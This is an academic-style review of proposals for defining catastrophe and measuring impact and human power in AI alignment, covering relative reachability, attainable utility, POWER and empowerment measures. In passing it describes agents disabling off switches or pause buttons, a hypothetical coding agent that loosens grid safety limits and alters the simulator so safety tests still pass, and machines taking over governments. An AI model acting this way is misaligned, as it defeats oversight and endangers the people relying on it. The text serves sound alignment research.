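"Doing nothing" is also harder to define outside a grid, which Krakovna (2019) listed as an open question in slides for a talk. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that an AI that does nothing differs from one that nobody deployed, because its presence can influence what happens. For example, people might rely on it or guard it. Another problem, which *Low impact* credits to Armstrong, arises when two AIs have the same task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each can then correctly calculate that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so together they could have an enormous effect with a penalty near zero.

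Relative reachability also depends on which states the *agent* can reach. In another small test, some agents could disable an off switch that might otherwise have stopped them before they reached their goal. With the inaction baseline, the agents that Krakovna and colleagues penalised only for losing reachability disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change in reachability, up or down, left it alone. But *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* explains that rescuing the vase from the belt also increases reachability, so penalising gains with the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to put the vase back. A penalty on losses could also miss the bloodless takeover of a government, which the state laws fail to count as a catastrophe, because although the citizens lose most of their options, the machine that now runs the country has probably gained some.

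### Every action is irreversible in some detail

A stronger objection is that almost nothing is reversible when described in enough detail. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that any action, or inaction, changes the future subtly but irreversibly. Washing a teacup removes traces that nobody could put back molecule by molecule. For most purposes the change is still reversible, because somebody can drink from the cup again. But if the police think the last person to use it was poisoned, washing it has destroyed the evidence for good. The water and the cup are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the physical facts whether the loss matters.

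Relative reachability has this problem when it counts states. If we replace vase B in the four-state world with a person whom the agent could kill, killing the person makes two of the four states unreachable, just as breaking vase A does, so each act has a loss of 0.5. If a more precise description distinguishes a thousand patterns in which the vase could shatter, the vase has 1,001 possible conditions and the person has two, which makes 2,002 states. After the agent breaks the vase, it can reach only two of them, with the vase in that one pattern and the person alive or dead. The loss is 2,000/2,002, or more than 0.99. After it kills the person, it can still reach the 1,001 states in which the person is dead, so the loss is still 0.5. Breaking the vase now counts as nearly twice as bad as killing the person, although only the description has changed, as with the fan and the sleeper.

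Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, give a newer example, in which an agent moves through a grid based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. In a simple version of the grid, an agent with no penalty for side effects rescued the trapped person about 99% of the time, but only because the vat stood on its shortest route. Adding a penalty for side effects cut the rescue rate to 0.3%, and nearly all the vats survived. With both the penalty and a reward based on the trapped person's situation, the rate returned to over 99%. If a measure of damage gives no special weight to the person, an agent penalized by it can save the vat and leave the person trapped.

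So the states need weights. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting them because people often value being able to reach some states much more than others, and they propose that the agent could learn the weights from human feedback. The definition is then no longer strictly value-free, because whoever sets the weights decides what matters.

Letting a designer choose the weights might not give up much of the definition's independence from human values. In the example with the vase and the person, the designer could ignore the exact pattern of the shards and give no weight to states in which the person is dead. That leaves two states, in which the person is alive and the vase is either whole or broken. If each has a weight of 1/2, breaking the vase scores 1/2 and killing the person scores 1, so a threshold of 3/4 would separate them. The designer doesn't have to decide how many vases a life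 is worth or whether the vase is beautiful, and two people who disagree about most things could accept the same weights.

This reply seems right for very unequal losses that somebody has thought to describe. It is weaker for anything the designer left out, since a state can't be given a weight if the description can't express it. *Low impact* suggests a more modest use for the measure that would help here. The AI could list a plan's largest predicted effects and ask its operators about each one. For a cancer cure, they could approve healthier patients, lower hospital incomes and a larger population, and tell the AI to keep its other effects small. The operators would supply the values, but only if the list described effects in terms they understood, because they couldn't tell from an accurate list of displaced air molecules that somebody was going to die.

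## Why does a value-neutral definition seem to need a theory of impact?

A state's weight measures how much somebody wants to keep that state reachable. In *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of illustrated posts written as TurnTrout, Alex Turner starts from what agents want instead of from states. He argues that an event has impact on an agent if it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants. On this view, a broken vase matters because somebody wanted the vase, and adding up reachable states weighted by how much people care about them is an indirect way to reach the same answer.

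An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is the most utility it can expect to achieve from its present situation. The tea robot's attainable utility is 9 if the goal is only to have tea on the table, because its best plan is to go straight through. It is 17.29 if the goal also includes the vase. Suppose that, before the robot moves, either a cat knocks over the vase or the robot's battery dies.

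| What happens first | Attainable utility, tea only | Attainable utility, tea and vase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 17.29 |
| A cat breaks the vase | 9 | 9 |
| The battery dies | 0 | 10 |

The broken vase has no impact on a robot that only wants tea, but it is a loss of 8.29 for one that also wants the vase intact. The dead battery is bad for both robots, even though it looks much like a charged one.

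Turner supports the theory by asking which events feel like a big deal. If something rearranged stars that nobody could ever reach, the physical change would be enormous but wouldn't matter to us. A passenger who gives a taxi driver an address changes what the driver does next, but not how well the driver can get what he wants. A $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to somebody who had no idea what anything is made of, which Turner takes as evidence that our sense of impact isn't about particles or objects. These examples are evidence about intuitions, mostly Turner's own, though he also tried them on friends. He admits that some of his conclusions may hold only for people like him.

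Turner imagines robots that value only collections of pebbles. One day every pebble turns into a block of obsidian, which the robots consider worthless. This is a *value-specific catastrophe*, meaning that it is disastrous only for agents with one or a few particular goals. Humans would hardly mind. An asteroid hitting the Earth is an *objective catastrophe* because it is disastrous for agents there with widely different goals. A pebble-collecting robot visiting the Earth would lose as much as anyone else there, though robots that stayed at home would lose nothing. An agent that thought every outcome equally good wouldn't mind the asteroid either, but Turner sets such agents aside because they wouldn't do much.

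Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, adds that impact is comparative. If people had grown up expecting the sun to explode, learning that it won't would be a very big deal. Since nobody expects an explosion, the sun's survival has no impact on anyone. This may be right about how impact feels, but it creates a problem for defining catastrophe. Suppose astronomers announce that an asteroid will certainly hit the Earth in ten years. People's beliefs about what they can attain would collapse at the announcement and change little when the asteroid hits, so the definition would count the announcement as the catastrophe. Greaves had the same difficulty with the discovery of a secretly permanent dictatorship. A definition of catastrophe should instead compare what agents really can attain after an event with what they could have attained without it. That comparison needs a baseline, which brings all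 the problems that baselines caused for relative reachability.

### Four steps from goals to impact

The argument that a value-neutral definition needs a theory of impact runs as follows:

1. Any event is catastrophic for some possible goal.
2. A neutral definition therefore has to compare an event's effects across many goals.
3. That comparison needs an account of how the event changes what agents can attain for each goal.
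4. Such an account is a theory of impact.

The claim that any event is catastrophic for some goal is mathematically true, as the shoelace agent shows. Leaving out silly goals to avoid this result requires deciding which goals count. Turner notes that in most simple models of an agent's environment, most reward functions offer several ways of accumulating reward, so one event rarely ruins everything. But these functions assign rewards to states, so they can't express the wish that nobody should ever have tied a shoe unless the description of a state includes a record of past shoe-tying. Considering only such functions therefore already excludes some goals.

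A value-neutral definition seems to need a theory of impact to explain why it counts some events as catastrophes and not others. Applying the definition doesn't require such a theory. A designer could list forbidden events, such as asteroid strikes, nuclear wars and the loss of the atmosphere, and an inspector could check for them without comparing how they affect different goals. But the choice of events still has to be justified. Greaves starts from the extinction of humanity rather than of some other species because she finds it plausible that losing humanity would reduce expected value by much more. To decide when an extinction is premature, as her revised definition requires, we need to know how much harm an early end would do, and to whom.

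A list also gives no guidance about events that its writer didn't foresee, so it can do without a theory of impact only if it is complete. The two state laws don't cover a bloodless takeover of a government. Somebody who wants to add it needs a reason, and an obvious one is that the citizens can no longer get much of what they might want, which is already part of a theory of impact. Courts extend lists by analogy without any explicit theory, but judges share a rough sense of what matters to people, and a machine might not.

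The third claim is that the comparison must concern what agents can *attain*. The best technical reason for measuring abilities instead of results is that a goal and its opposite would cancel out if a definition asked how good the event itself is by the standard of each goal. Their attainable utilities don't cancel out. Suppose the goals are "tea on the table" and "no tea on the table", each worth 1 if achieved and 0 if not. While the robot works, it can achieve either, so the two attainable utilities add up to 2. When its battery dies, the tea stays where it is, so one goal is certain, the other is impossible, and the total falls to 1. In general, if an agent goes from having a choice to having none, the combined attainable utility of a goal and its opposite falls or stays the same.

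Another way to avoid the cancellation is to consider one set of values at a time. Marklund and colleagues do this when they judge a course of events by how much of the designer's reward it actually produces. They too have an account of how much an event matters and to whom, so they have a theory of impact in the broad sense. If the term is used that broadly, the last step is nearly true by definition and the whole argument is hard to resist, but it doesn't show that the theory has to be Turner's.

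We can measure impact without first knowing what a catastrophe is, because attainable utility depends only on a goal, what the agent can do, and how the world responds. That avoids one circularity, but choosing which goals to include introduces a milder one. Suppose a designer tries several collections of goals and keeps the one under which asteroids and nuclear wars score badly and tied shoelaces don't. The definition will match the designer's view of asteroids because the designer chose the goals to make it match. It could still be useful for judging new cases, but it couldn't settle a dispute between people who would have chosen different collections.

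### Averaging over goals

Turner and several co-authors proposed a formula in 2021 that compares situations across goals by taking an average. It measures an agent's *power* in a state s, and they write the name in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)] over reward functions R drawn from a distribution D

V*(s) is the agent's attainable utility for the reward function R, meaning the expected return from following the best policy from s, including the reward R(s) for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The fraction in front, which uses the discount factor γ, scales the result so that POWER is between 0 and 1 whenever all the rewards are.

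Suppose an agent can make one move, into any of k states, and must then stay there forever. If D draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is the average value of the highest reward, which is k/(k + 1). POWER is 0.9 with nine states to choose from and falls to 0.5 if a disaster leaves only one.

POWER doesn't fall to 0 when the agent has no choices left, because the one remaining state is still worth 0.5 on average. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, requires a measure of power to depend on the agent's ability to change outcomes, not on how good the available outcomes happen to be. He says that POWER fails this test. He also objects to its dependence on D, which critics of theorems about power-seeking think is mostly responsible for the theorems' results.

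The effect of D is easy to see with a small set of goals. In this example, an asteroid makes three of them impossible but makes it easier to prevent suffering, because those it kills can no longer suffer.

| Goal | Attainable utility before | Attainable utility after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep people alive | 10 | 0 |
| Make music | 10 | 0 |
| Build red cubes | 10 | 0 |
| Prevent suffering | 4 | 10 |
| Average, equal weights | 8.5 | 2.5 |
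| Average, 90% of the weight on preventing suffering | 4.6 | 9.0 |

With equal weights, the asteroid strike cuts the weighted average by more than half. With 90% of the weight on preventing suffering, the strike nearly doubles the average and so counts as an improvement. The strike switches from lowering the average to raising it when the weight on preventing suffering passes 62.5%. People who agree on every number in the first four rows can therefore still disagree about whether the strike was a catastrophe.

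Equal weights are not neutral, because they depend on how somebody has divided up the goals. If we replace "prevent suffering" with 27 goals, one for each of 27 species, and give all 30 goals equal weight, preventing suffering again has 90% of the total. The scale is also a choice. If we multiply the figures for preventing suffering by ten, they go from 40 to 100, and the equally weighted average rises from 17.5 to 25. Giving every goal the same range would prevent this, but it would also treat the difference between the best and worst outcomes as equally important to somebody who wants red cubes and somebody who wants an end to torture. Choosing a distribution, even a uniform one, is therefore a value judgement.

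The 4 in the table also depends on an assumption about what people can do. Attainable utility is the result of the best available plan, so people who could destroy the world themselves could achieve 10 for preventing suffering before the asteroid came. The asteroid increases a goal's attainable utility only if it does something the agent couldn't have done. For an agent that could have produced the same result, no choice of weights would make the strike a gain.

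Oberman uses this kind of comparison to avoid weights. An agent is at least as powerful in one situation as in another if, for *every* utility function, it can do at least as well in the first. But many situations can't be ranked this way. Oberman's example is a wealthy but housebound person and a poor but mobile one, each of whom can do things the other can't. With the figures in the table, the Earth before the asteroid and the Earth after it can't be ranked either, so without weights we would have to leave the strike unclassified.

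### Do human catastrophes destroy power?

Disagreement about weights would matter less in practice if the events that ruin human lives nearly always ruined most other goals too. Writing as TurnTrout in 2020, Turner argued that most human catastrophes are objective in this sense. He thinks people can build a better future if they have energy, resources, time and competence. Much of what they care about roughly adds up across space and time, so something bad in one place doesn't stop them from improving things in another. They also have many different sources of value.

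Turner considers a psychological trauma that leaves humans unable to get what they want but doesn't affect trout or machines. He argues that the traumatised people have lost power in general, rather than suffered a value-specific catastrophe, because they would also be worse at building red cubes, looking at blue things and surviving. This seems right, but it uses "objective" in a slightly different sense. The asteroid harms many kinds of agent, whereas the trauma harms one kind of agent across many goals. If a definition averaged over all agents, including every trout, the trauma might barely affect the result. Other events help one kind of agent and harm another. In another of Turner's examples, the sea covers a forest, which makes deer less able to survive there and fish more able to.

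Kaj Sotala suggested in a comment that human values and power might overlap because many of our values may be ways of keeping our abilities, even if they don't feel that way to us. He mentioned the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, which psychologists study in self-determination theory. He also suggested that repeating one experience forever seems terrible partly because it wouldn't help anybody avoid catastrophes. Turner agreed that some human values probably developed because they help preserve attainable utility.

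But a tendency that developed under ordinary conditions may not persist under unusual ones. Suppose everyone takes a pill that makes murder seem acceptable. The best plan for a peaceful society is as available as before, so the attainable utility of peace hasn't changed, but people won't follow the plan. Any measure based on the best available plan has this weakness, and Greaves rejected one reading of humanity's potential for the same reason.

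Andrew Jacob Sauer argued that some outcomes are much worse than a loss of power. A machine with the goal of harming people could make things worse than extinction would, and calling both outcomes catastrophes hides the difference. Suppose such a machine is about to escape, and you have another machine in a box whose only goal is to make paperclips, even if that uses up the whole Earth. Sauer thinks you should release the paperclip machine, even though this makes a catastrophe almost certain.

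Suppose that in his example a good future is worth 100, a world of paperclips 0 and the hostile machine's world −1,000, and that the hostile machine has a 90% chance of escaping. If you do nothing, the chance of catastrophe is 90% and the expected value is −890. If you release the paperclip machine and it takes over first, the chance of catastrophe is about 100% and the expected value is about 0. Turner agreed with Sauer, and replied that he never meant a catastrophe to be the worst possible outcome. The category can be useful even if some catastrophes are worse than others, but an agent that only minimised the probability of catastrophe would wrongly do nothing here.

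Charlie Steiner raised the more serious question of whether the overlap would hold under optimisation. He granted that most objective catastrophes are also catastrophes for humans. But a powerful agent that pursues a goal while avoiding objective catastrophes still seems to have a reason to remove humans from control, which is about the worst thing it could do to them without causing an objective catastrophe. Turner replied that he wasn't proposing that a machine optimise for the definition. He used it as a concept in his conjecture about why capable agents with the wrong goals would tend to cause catastrophes.

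The reply is fair, but it limits what anyone can do with the definition. Asteroids and epidemics don't depend on where we draw the line between catastrophes and other events, so a rough overlap is enough to classify most of them correctly. But an agent that searches thoroughly for the most effective permitted plan is likely to find any permitted plans that are terrible for people and useful to the agent.

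### Whose power counts?

Turner illustrates the problem with a settler who builds a home on good land, then loses it to an intruder who fortifies the place and hires guards to keep the settler out. The intruder can now farm, trade, or leave and let the settler have the land back, though he may not choose to do what the settler wants. He can use the land to achieve most goals, but the settler no longer can.

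A machine can calculate attainable utility most easily for itself. Steven Byrnes asked in a comment whether a machine would find it any easier to locate attainable utility in its picture of the world than to locate human beings. Turner replied that a machine can calculate it from the machine's own reward, without locating a human. This is convenient for an engineer, but the machine's own abilities are a poor guide to whether it has harmed people. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make a similar criticism of earlier impact measures, including relative reachability. Those measures quantify what an agent's actions rule out from the agent's perspective, whereas Heitzig and Potham want to measure what humans can do.

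Their first version of the measure, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), estimates how many goals a person can effectively reach. A goal is a set of states that the person might want to bring about. V(g) is the probability that goal g comes about if the person is trying to achieve it, given their limited information and rationality and what everyone else does. The person's power, in bits, is then

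W = log₂ X, where X = the sum of V(g)² over all possible goals g

The exponent can vary, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2 and a power of 1 bit. A person who can choose only between two coin tosses can reach any of four outcomes with probability 1/2. Their X is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so their power is 0 bits. The exponent gives more weight to goals that the person can reach reliably.

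Because V(g) accounts for people's mistakes, extra options can reduce a person's power. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where ζ is the exponent and β measures how reliably the person picks the right option. With ζ at 2 and β at 3, this is about 19, and more options would leave the person less able to get what they want. POWER assumes that the person always chooses perfectly, so extra options never reduce it. However, neither measure would detect the pill that makes murder seem acceptable, because V(g) measures how well people would do if they had a goal, whether or not they still have it.

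To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham add up 1/X for everyone and treat a larger total as worse. They also raise the total to a power slightly above 1, which doesn't change how it ranks situations at any one time. Suppose each of three citizens can reach eight goals for certain. One of them then takes over and can reach 1,000, while the other two are left with one outcome that they can't influence. The average number of reachable goals rises from 8 to 334, and the average power in bits rises from 3 to about 3.3. But the sum of 1/X rises from 0.375 to 2.001, more than five times as high. No gain for the new ruler could make up for this, because the other two people already contribute 2. If a machine took over instead, its gains wouldn't enter the sum. The measure could therefore identify a bloodless takeover.

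Heitzig and Potham tested the approach in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated human from their goal. They trained a robot to increase the human's power without telling it the goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The test was very simple, and their analysis of other situations is less reassuring. They expect that a robot would usually disable a button that could destroy it, since people can do more with its help. If the robot estimated that it greatly increased people's power, it might also disable its pause button, so people's power could increase by this measure even as they lost the ability to stop the robot.

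The 2026 paper derives a similar formula from axioms. One of them, neutrality, requires a person's power to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Suppose a government abolishes the choice between two candidates and introduces three new television channels. If each candidate and each channel counts as one goal, the person has gained power. We could change the result by dividing the consequences of the election more finely, just as the number of ways a vase can shatter affected relative reachability. Heitzig and Potham hope to obtain the possible goals from large language models, whose training data contains statistical information about what people generally want. The machine then wouldn't have to guess any individual's goals, but the list would still reflect human values. Other axioms are moral principles that many people would accept. They express an aversion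 to inequality and limit how far one person's gains can make up for another's losses.

Oberman takes a different approach to human power, in a model of a machine that can only give advice. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they had already decided to do. Their power consists of what they can guarantee, whatever the machine says. For each utility function u, this is

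W(u) = the highest value, over the person's policies, of the lowest expected utility that the machine's messages could cause

In Oberman's simplest example, the person chooses between A and B in each round and values only A, which is worth 1. The machine could recommend B every time, so the person can guarantee only 1 − ε per round. Somebody who valued only B would have the same guarantee, because the machine could recommend A. Oberman proves that increasing ε never improves the guarantee, whatever the utility function. The proof requires that the machine can recommend anything the person could do, and that the person's own decisions ignore the machine's recommendations. Under those conditions, we don't need to weigh any goals against each other to conclude that greater influence leaves the person no more powerful, and usually less.

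The loss can also build up without any single catastrophic event. In the example, each message that encourages dependence raises ε by 1% of the remaining distance to 1. The machine is optimized for the person's approval, which these messages reduce slightly now but increase later. With Oberman's figures, a discount factor of 0.95 and no limit on the length of the relationship, the optimal policy under his formula is to send 64 of these messages and then stop. By then ε is about 0.47, and the person can guarantee only about 53% of what they could at the start. Each message has very little effect, so whether there has been a large loss depends on whether we treat the messages as one event, as with Stefánsson's road deaths.

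Oberman's guarantee assumes that the machine might give the worst possible advice, even if it never does. He presents this as a normative commitment and compares it with the republican idea that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Turner's definition leads to a different judgement. When Sauer objected that humans would lose control even if a friendly machine took over, Turner replied that a powerful agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it, so its arrival isn't a catastrophe. But by Oberman's measure, people who followed everything such a machine told them could guarantee almost nothing for themselves. Oberman does subtract a separate credit for useful advice when he calculates a person's total loss, but people who mainly value independence will still see more of a loss in this dependence than people who mainly value results.

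Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system used on a large scale might run into difficulties over who counts as human, and over population ethics, the study of how to value the creation and loss of lives. In their own sum, for example, each person adds a positive amount, and a larger sum is worse. If we removed people when they died, killing one of three citizens with eight goals each would improve the sum from 0.375 to 0.25. An asteroid that killed everyone would reduce it to 0, the best possible result. To avoid this, we have to keep the dead in the sum and treat them as having no influence over what happens. Each dead person would then add at least 1 if every possible future fulfils exactly one of that person's goals. The sum would still leave out the trout that died with them.

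## Can catastrophe be measured against a world unrelated to human preferences?

Averaging over goals or people requires somebody to choose the weights. Marklund and colleagues avoid that choice by judging an agent by a single set of preferences, the designer's, which they leave unspecified. To decide how bad a result must be to count as a catastrophe, they compare it with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and with a world that develops in a way unrelated to the designer's preferences.

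Researchers more often measure performance against the best possible result. Marklund and colleagues object that this can't distinguish an agent that helps less than it could have from one that does harm, as in the example of the tea robot that stayed put.

Measuring from the worst possible result has a different problem, which is that it can make losing everything look like a minor setback. In their example, a designer with a phobia of spiders is building a city in the computer game Minecraft. The worst possible city is one where every building looks like a giant spider. Flattening the city would be far less bad, but it is closer to what people fear from a machine with the wrong goal, since such a machine has no particular reason to build what its designer hates. If the best city is worth 200, the present one 100, a flattened site 0 and the spider city −1,000, then on a scale from 0 for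 the worst to 1 for the best, the present city scores 0.92 and the flattened site 0.83.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) measures catastrophe against the worst case. Its definition matches the one with two blanks in *when is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, and a goal counts as fully catastrophic if it pushes expected human value down to the lowest possible level. In one of the paper's examples, a machine sets the switches at a railway junction for two trains. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which is a crash. Calling the crash a catastrophe seems right. But if a new track layout made the crash impossible, the worst remaining setting would be the one worth 0.4, which only slows a train down. A machine that aimed for that setting would be fully catastrophic by the same definition.

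Cross and colleagues use "η-catastrophic" for partial catastrophes, with η as a fixed ceiling on human value. Marklund and colleagues use the same term, but their η is a fraction of a loss.

### Baseline value and orthogonal value

The *baseline value*, written V∅, is the return the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. This differs from the inaction baseline in impact measures. On the winding road, for example, a human would be driving the car.

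Marklund and colleagues also considered comparing an agent with one that acts at random, a fairly common baseline in experiments. A random agent would almost certainly change very little in Minecraft but might wreck everything in some other environment, so the meaning of the comparison would depend on the environment.

The *orthogonal value*, V⊥, is the expected return of a course of events that is statistically independent of the designer's reward function, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The course of events must also have the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one that takes the shortest computer program to describe.

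Independence alone wouldn't be enough. If someone draws up a detailed plan for a pleasant town without consulting the designer, the plan contains no information about this particular designer, but most designers would still quite like the town. The simplicity condition rules out such a town because describing it would take a long program.

An agent's performance V, which is its expected return by the designer's standard, is *η-catastrophic* if

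V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅

Here η is a number from 0 to 1, and higher numbers mean worse catastrophes. If the baseline value is above the orthogonal value, we can rearrange the formula as

(V∅ − V) / (V∅ − V⊥) ≥ η

If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, an agent that lowers the expected return to 30 is 0.7-catastrophic. The gap between the two values consists of what people have already achieved and what they would probably go on to achieve, so the fraction measures how much of this the agent undoes or prevents. Greaves's definition also measures a loss as a fraction of a gap, but the bottom of her scale is extinction.

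### A marker on a grid

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. Opposite edges join, so a marker that leaves on the left comes back on the right. The designer likes one square best and most wants to avoid another. The reward for having the marker on a square s is

r*(s) = e^(−a²/50) − e^(−b²/50)

where a is the number of steps from s to the favourite square and b is the number of steps to the hated one. If the hated square is far away, the reward is about 1 on the favourite square, 0.61 five steps from it and 0.01 fifteen steps from it. Each of the two squares is equally likely to be anywhere on the grid.

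The marker starts fairly close to the favourite square because people have been at work before the agent arrives. Marklund and colleagues draw a maximum distance at random, averaging 9.6 steps, and then pick a starting square within that distance. Without an agent, the marker has an 80% chance each time of moving one step closer to the favourite square, and otherwise stays where it is.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which about 4.1 comes from the favourable starting position and 3.7 from continued improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a path that carries no information about the designer is as likely to pass near the hated square as near the favourite. Performance is therefore 0.5-catastrophic if the expected return is 3.9 or less.

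| What happens to the marker | Expected return | Share of the gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| People keep improving its position, with no agent | 7.8 | 0 |
| The agent holds it on its starting square | 4.1 | 0.47 |
| It moves in a way unrelated to the designer's preferences | 0 | 1 |

Marklund and colleagues don't discuss the middle row, but it follows from their figures. Once somebody deploys the agent, only its actions move the marker. An agent that always chose to stay would destroy nothing but still come close to the 0.5 threshold, because it would prevent every future improvement. This seems like an advantage of the definition, because a permanent dictatorship that kept everyone as well off as they are today would also deprive people of whatever they would otherwise have achieved.

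The calculation depends on the assumption that people have been moving the marker towards their favourite square, but nobody needs to know where that square is.

Marklund and colleagues admit that a designer might not recognise any path through this grid as a catastrophe. The formula gives the size of a loss relative to the gap, but it doesn't show that losing the whole gap would be catastrophic in the ordinary sense. They use Minecraft to show this.

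### Twelve symbols of Python

Marklund and colleagues describe a world in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. The world has 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, each of which can contain any of 440 things, including empty air. A player has spent a long time improving this world and would go on building a city there without the agent's help.

In the programming language Python, the following expression gives every possible state of that world the same probability:

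`1/440**10**9`

The double asterisk means "to the power of". The expression has 12 symbols, not counting the standard opening shared by all the programs. A state drawn at random in this way is a cube of jumbled blocks. The chance that a given group of 100 cells contains one particular hut is 1 in 440¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶⁴, and the chance of finding the hut anywhere is still negligible with a billion places to look. A player who got this world instead of the city would have lost everything they had built.

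An even simpler distribution may exist, but its program can't be longer than 12 symbols. Marklund and colleagues argue that no program this short would do much better. To make good states likely, it would have to describe something the player wants, such as a beautiful park, and 12 symbols are probably too few for that. Twelve symbols are probably also too few to describe a building shaped like a spider, so the orthogonal value should be far above the worst case.

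This argument is informal. With the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, there are about 5 × 10²³ possible strings of 12 symbols, and Marklund and colleagues haven't checked them all. However, they do prove a related result. Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces a state x, and C(p) the length of the shortest program for a distribution p. If the language has k symbols, the probability that p gives to x is at most

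k^−(C(x) − C(p) − 2 log C(p) − c)

where the logarithm is to base k and c is a constant that depends on the language. To see why, suppose a short program made some state very likely. That state would come early in a list of the program's most probable states. "Run this program and take the fifth state on the list" would then be a short description of it. A state that has no short description therefore can't be very likely under a simple distribution.

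A player would probably be happy with any of a great many cities, so Marklund and colleagues also prove a version for sets of states. If only a tiny fraction of programs produce a desirable state, a simple distribution can't make desirable states much more likely than that fraction, but "much" allows for a large factor:

k^(C(p) + 2 log C(p) + c)

For a language with 100 symbols and a distribution that takes 12 symbols to describe, this is about 10²⁶ if c is 0 and 10⁴⁶ if c is 10. Marklund and colleagues don't give a value for c, so the result doesn't show whether 12 symbols of Python could describe something a player would like.

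### Does the programming language matter?

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which makes little difference for very long descriptions but can matter a great deal for short ones. Delahaye and Zenil write in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) that the possible constants vary so widely that they play a major role in practice. A constant of 20 would exceed the length of the entire program for the uniform distribution.

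Nobody has found a neutral way to choose the language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the choice of a reference machine (the idealised computer that runs the programs) as an unsolved problem. It shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing how to encode programs, and suggests that it may be easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

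In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to weight computers by how easily other computers could imitate them, giving less weight to those that were harder to imitate. He modeled computers imitating one another at random and hoped the weights would settle into a stable pattern, but he proved that no such pattern exists for the set of all computers. The reason for the failure suggested to him that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too, although restricting the set of computers might help in some cases.

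Marklund and colleagues expect the same conclusion about Minecraft to hold for every commonly used programming language. They accept that someone could construct a language in which the best possible state of the game is also the simplest, but they consider such cases pathological.

A less contrived example adds a one-symbol command to Python that uses a language model to turn a phrase into probabilities for Minecraft worlds. The command followed by "a nice city" is a program of exactly 12 symbols. It contains no information about this particular player, but most players would much prefer the result to a cube of jumbled blocks. The orthogonal value is low only if the programming language doesn't already have human tastes built into it. Python more or less meets this requirement, and insisting on it seems reasonable. But it is an extra requirement about values that doesn't follow from program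 length.

### Why the researchers changed their definition

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, used two reference points. One was what an agent with an unrelated goal would do. The other was the *contemporary value*, the best expected performance of a policy that contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. It would be useless but mostly harmless, so the researchers think of the contemporary value as the value of the designer's starting point.

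The *primordial value* is the best expected performance, judged by the designer's standard, of an agent that knows how the world works but optimises a reward function containing no information about the world or the designer. For instance, a superintelligent robot might maximise an arbitrary function of its camera images, and could rearrange the world into something unrecognisable in doing so.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it now. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a software change accepted. But a very capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the software still passes its safety tests. There would be fewer outages but a higher risk of a catastrophic blackout.

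The designer could put the threshold for catastrophe anywhere from the primordial value plus half a standard deviation up to the contemporary value. With a primordial value of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a contemporary value of 0.7, this allows any threshold from 0.07 to 0.7. An expected performance of 0.3 could then be catastrophic or not, depending on the designer's choice. The newer definition leaves the designer the same kind of choice, expressed as η.

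Marklund and colleagues gave up the unrelated agent as a reference point because it makes the definition depend on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. Suppose an agent in the player's city can only switch one lamp on or off. However capable it is, it won't destroy the city by pursuing an unrelated goal. If the player is equally likely to want the lamp on or off, a policy chosen blindly does as well as a goal chosen blindly. The contemporary and primordial values are then equal, so no threshold can lie between them. The orthogonal value doesn't depend on what the agent can do, so losing the city remains at the far end of the scale and the lamp hardly matters.

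The newer definition is also better for asking whether capable agents cause catastrophes, which is the question the earlier paper's theorems address. If "catastrophe" meant whatever an agent with an unrelated goal causes, we would learn little from a proof that such agents cause catastrophes.

### What the designer still has to supply

Once we have chosen a language, the orthogonal course of events doesn't depend on anybody's values. In Minecraft, the same jumbled blocks serve as the comparison for every player. But the value of those blocks and the baseline value both depend on the player, so the definition is still a template that can be applied to many different designers but requires a designer.

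The result also depends on whose preferences we use. Suppose a general orders a machine to take over a country, and it succeeds without hurting anyone. By the general's standard, the machine has performed well and caused no catastrophe. If we use the citizens' preferences instead, the same takeover might be 0.9-catastrophic. Combining the two sets of preferences would again raise the problem of how to weight them.

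The Minecraft argument works only for designers who want something complicated. A player who wants a world of nothing but air can describe it with a short program. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering would be satisfied with jumbled blocks, because blocks can't suffer. For these people, the orthogonal value could be higher than the baseline, and the formula would no longer make sense.

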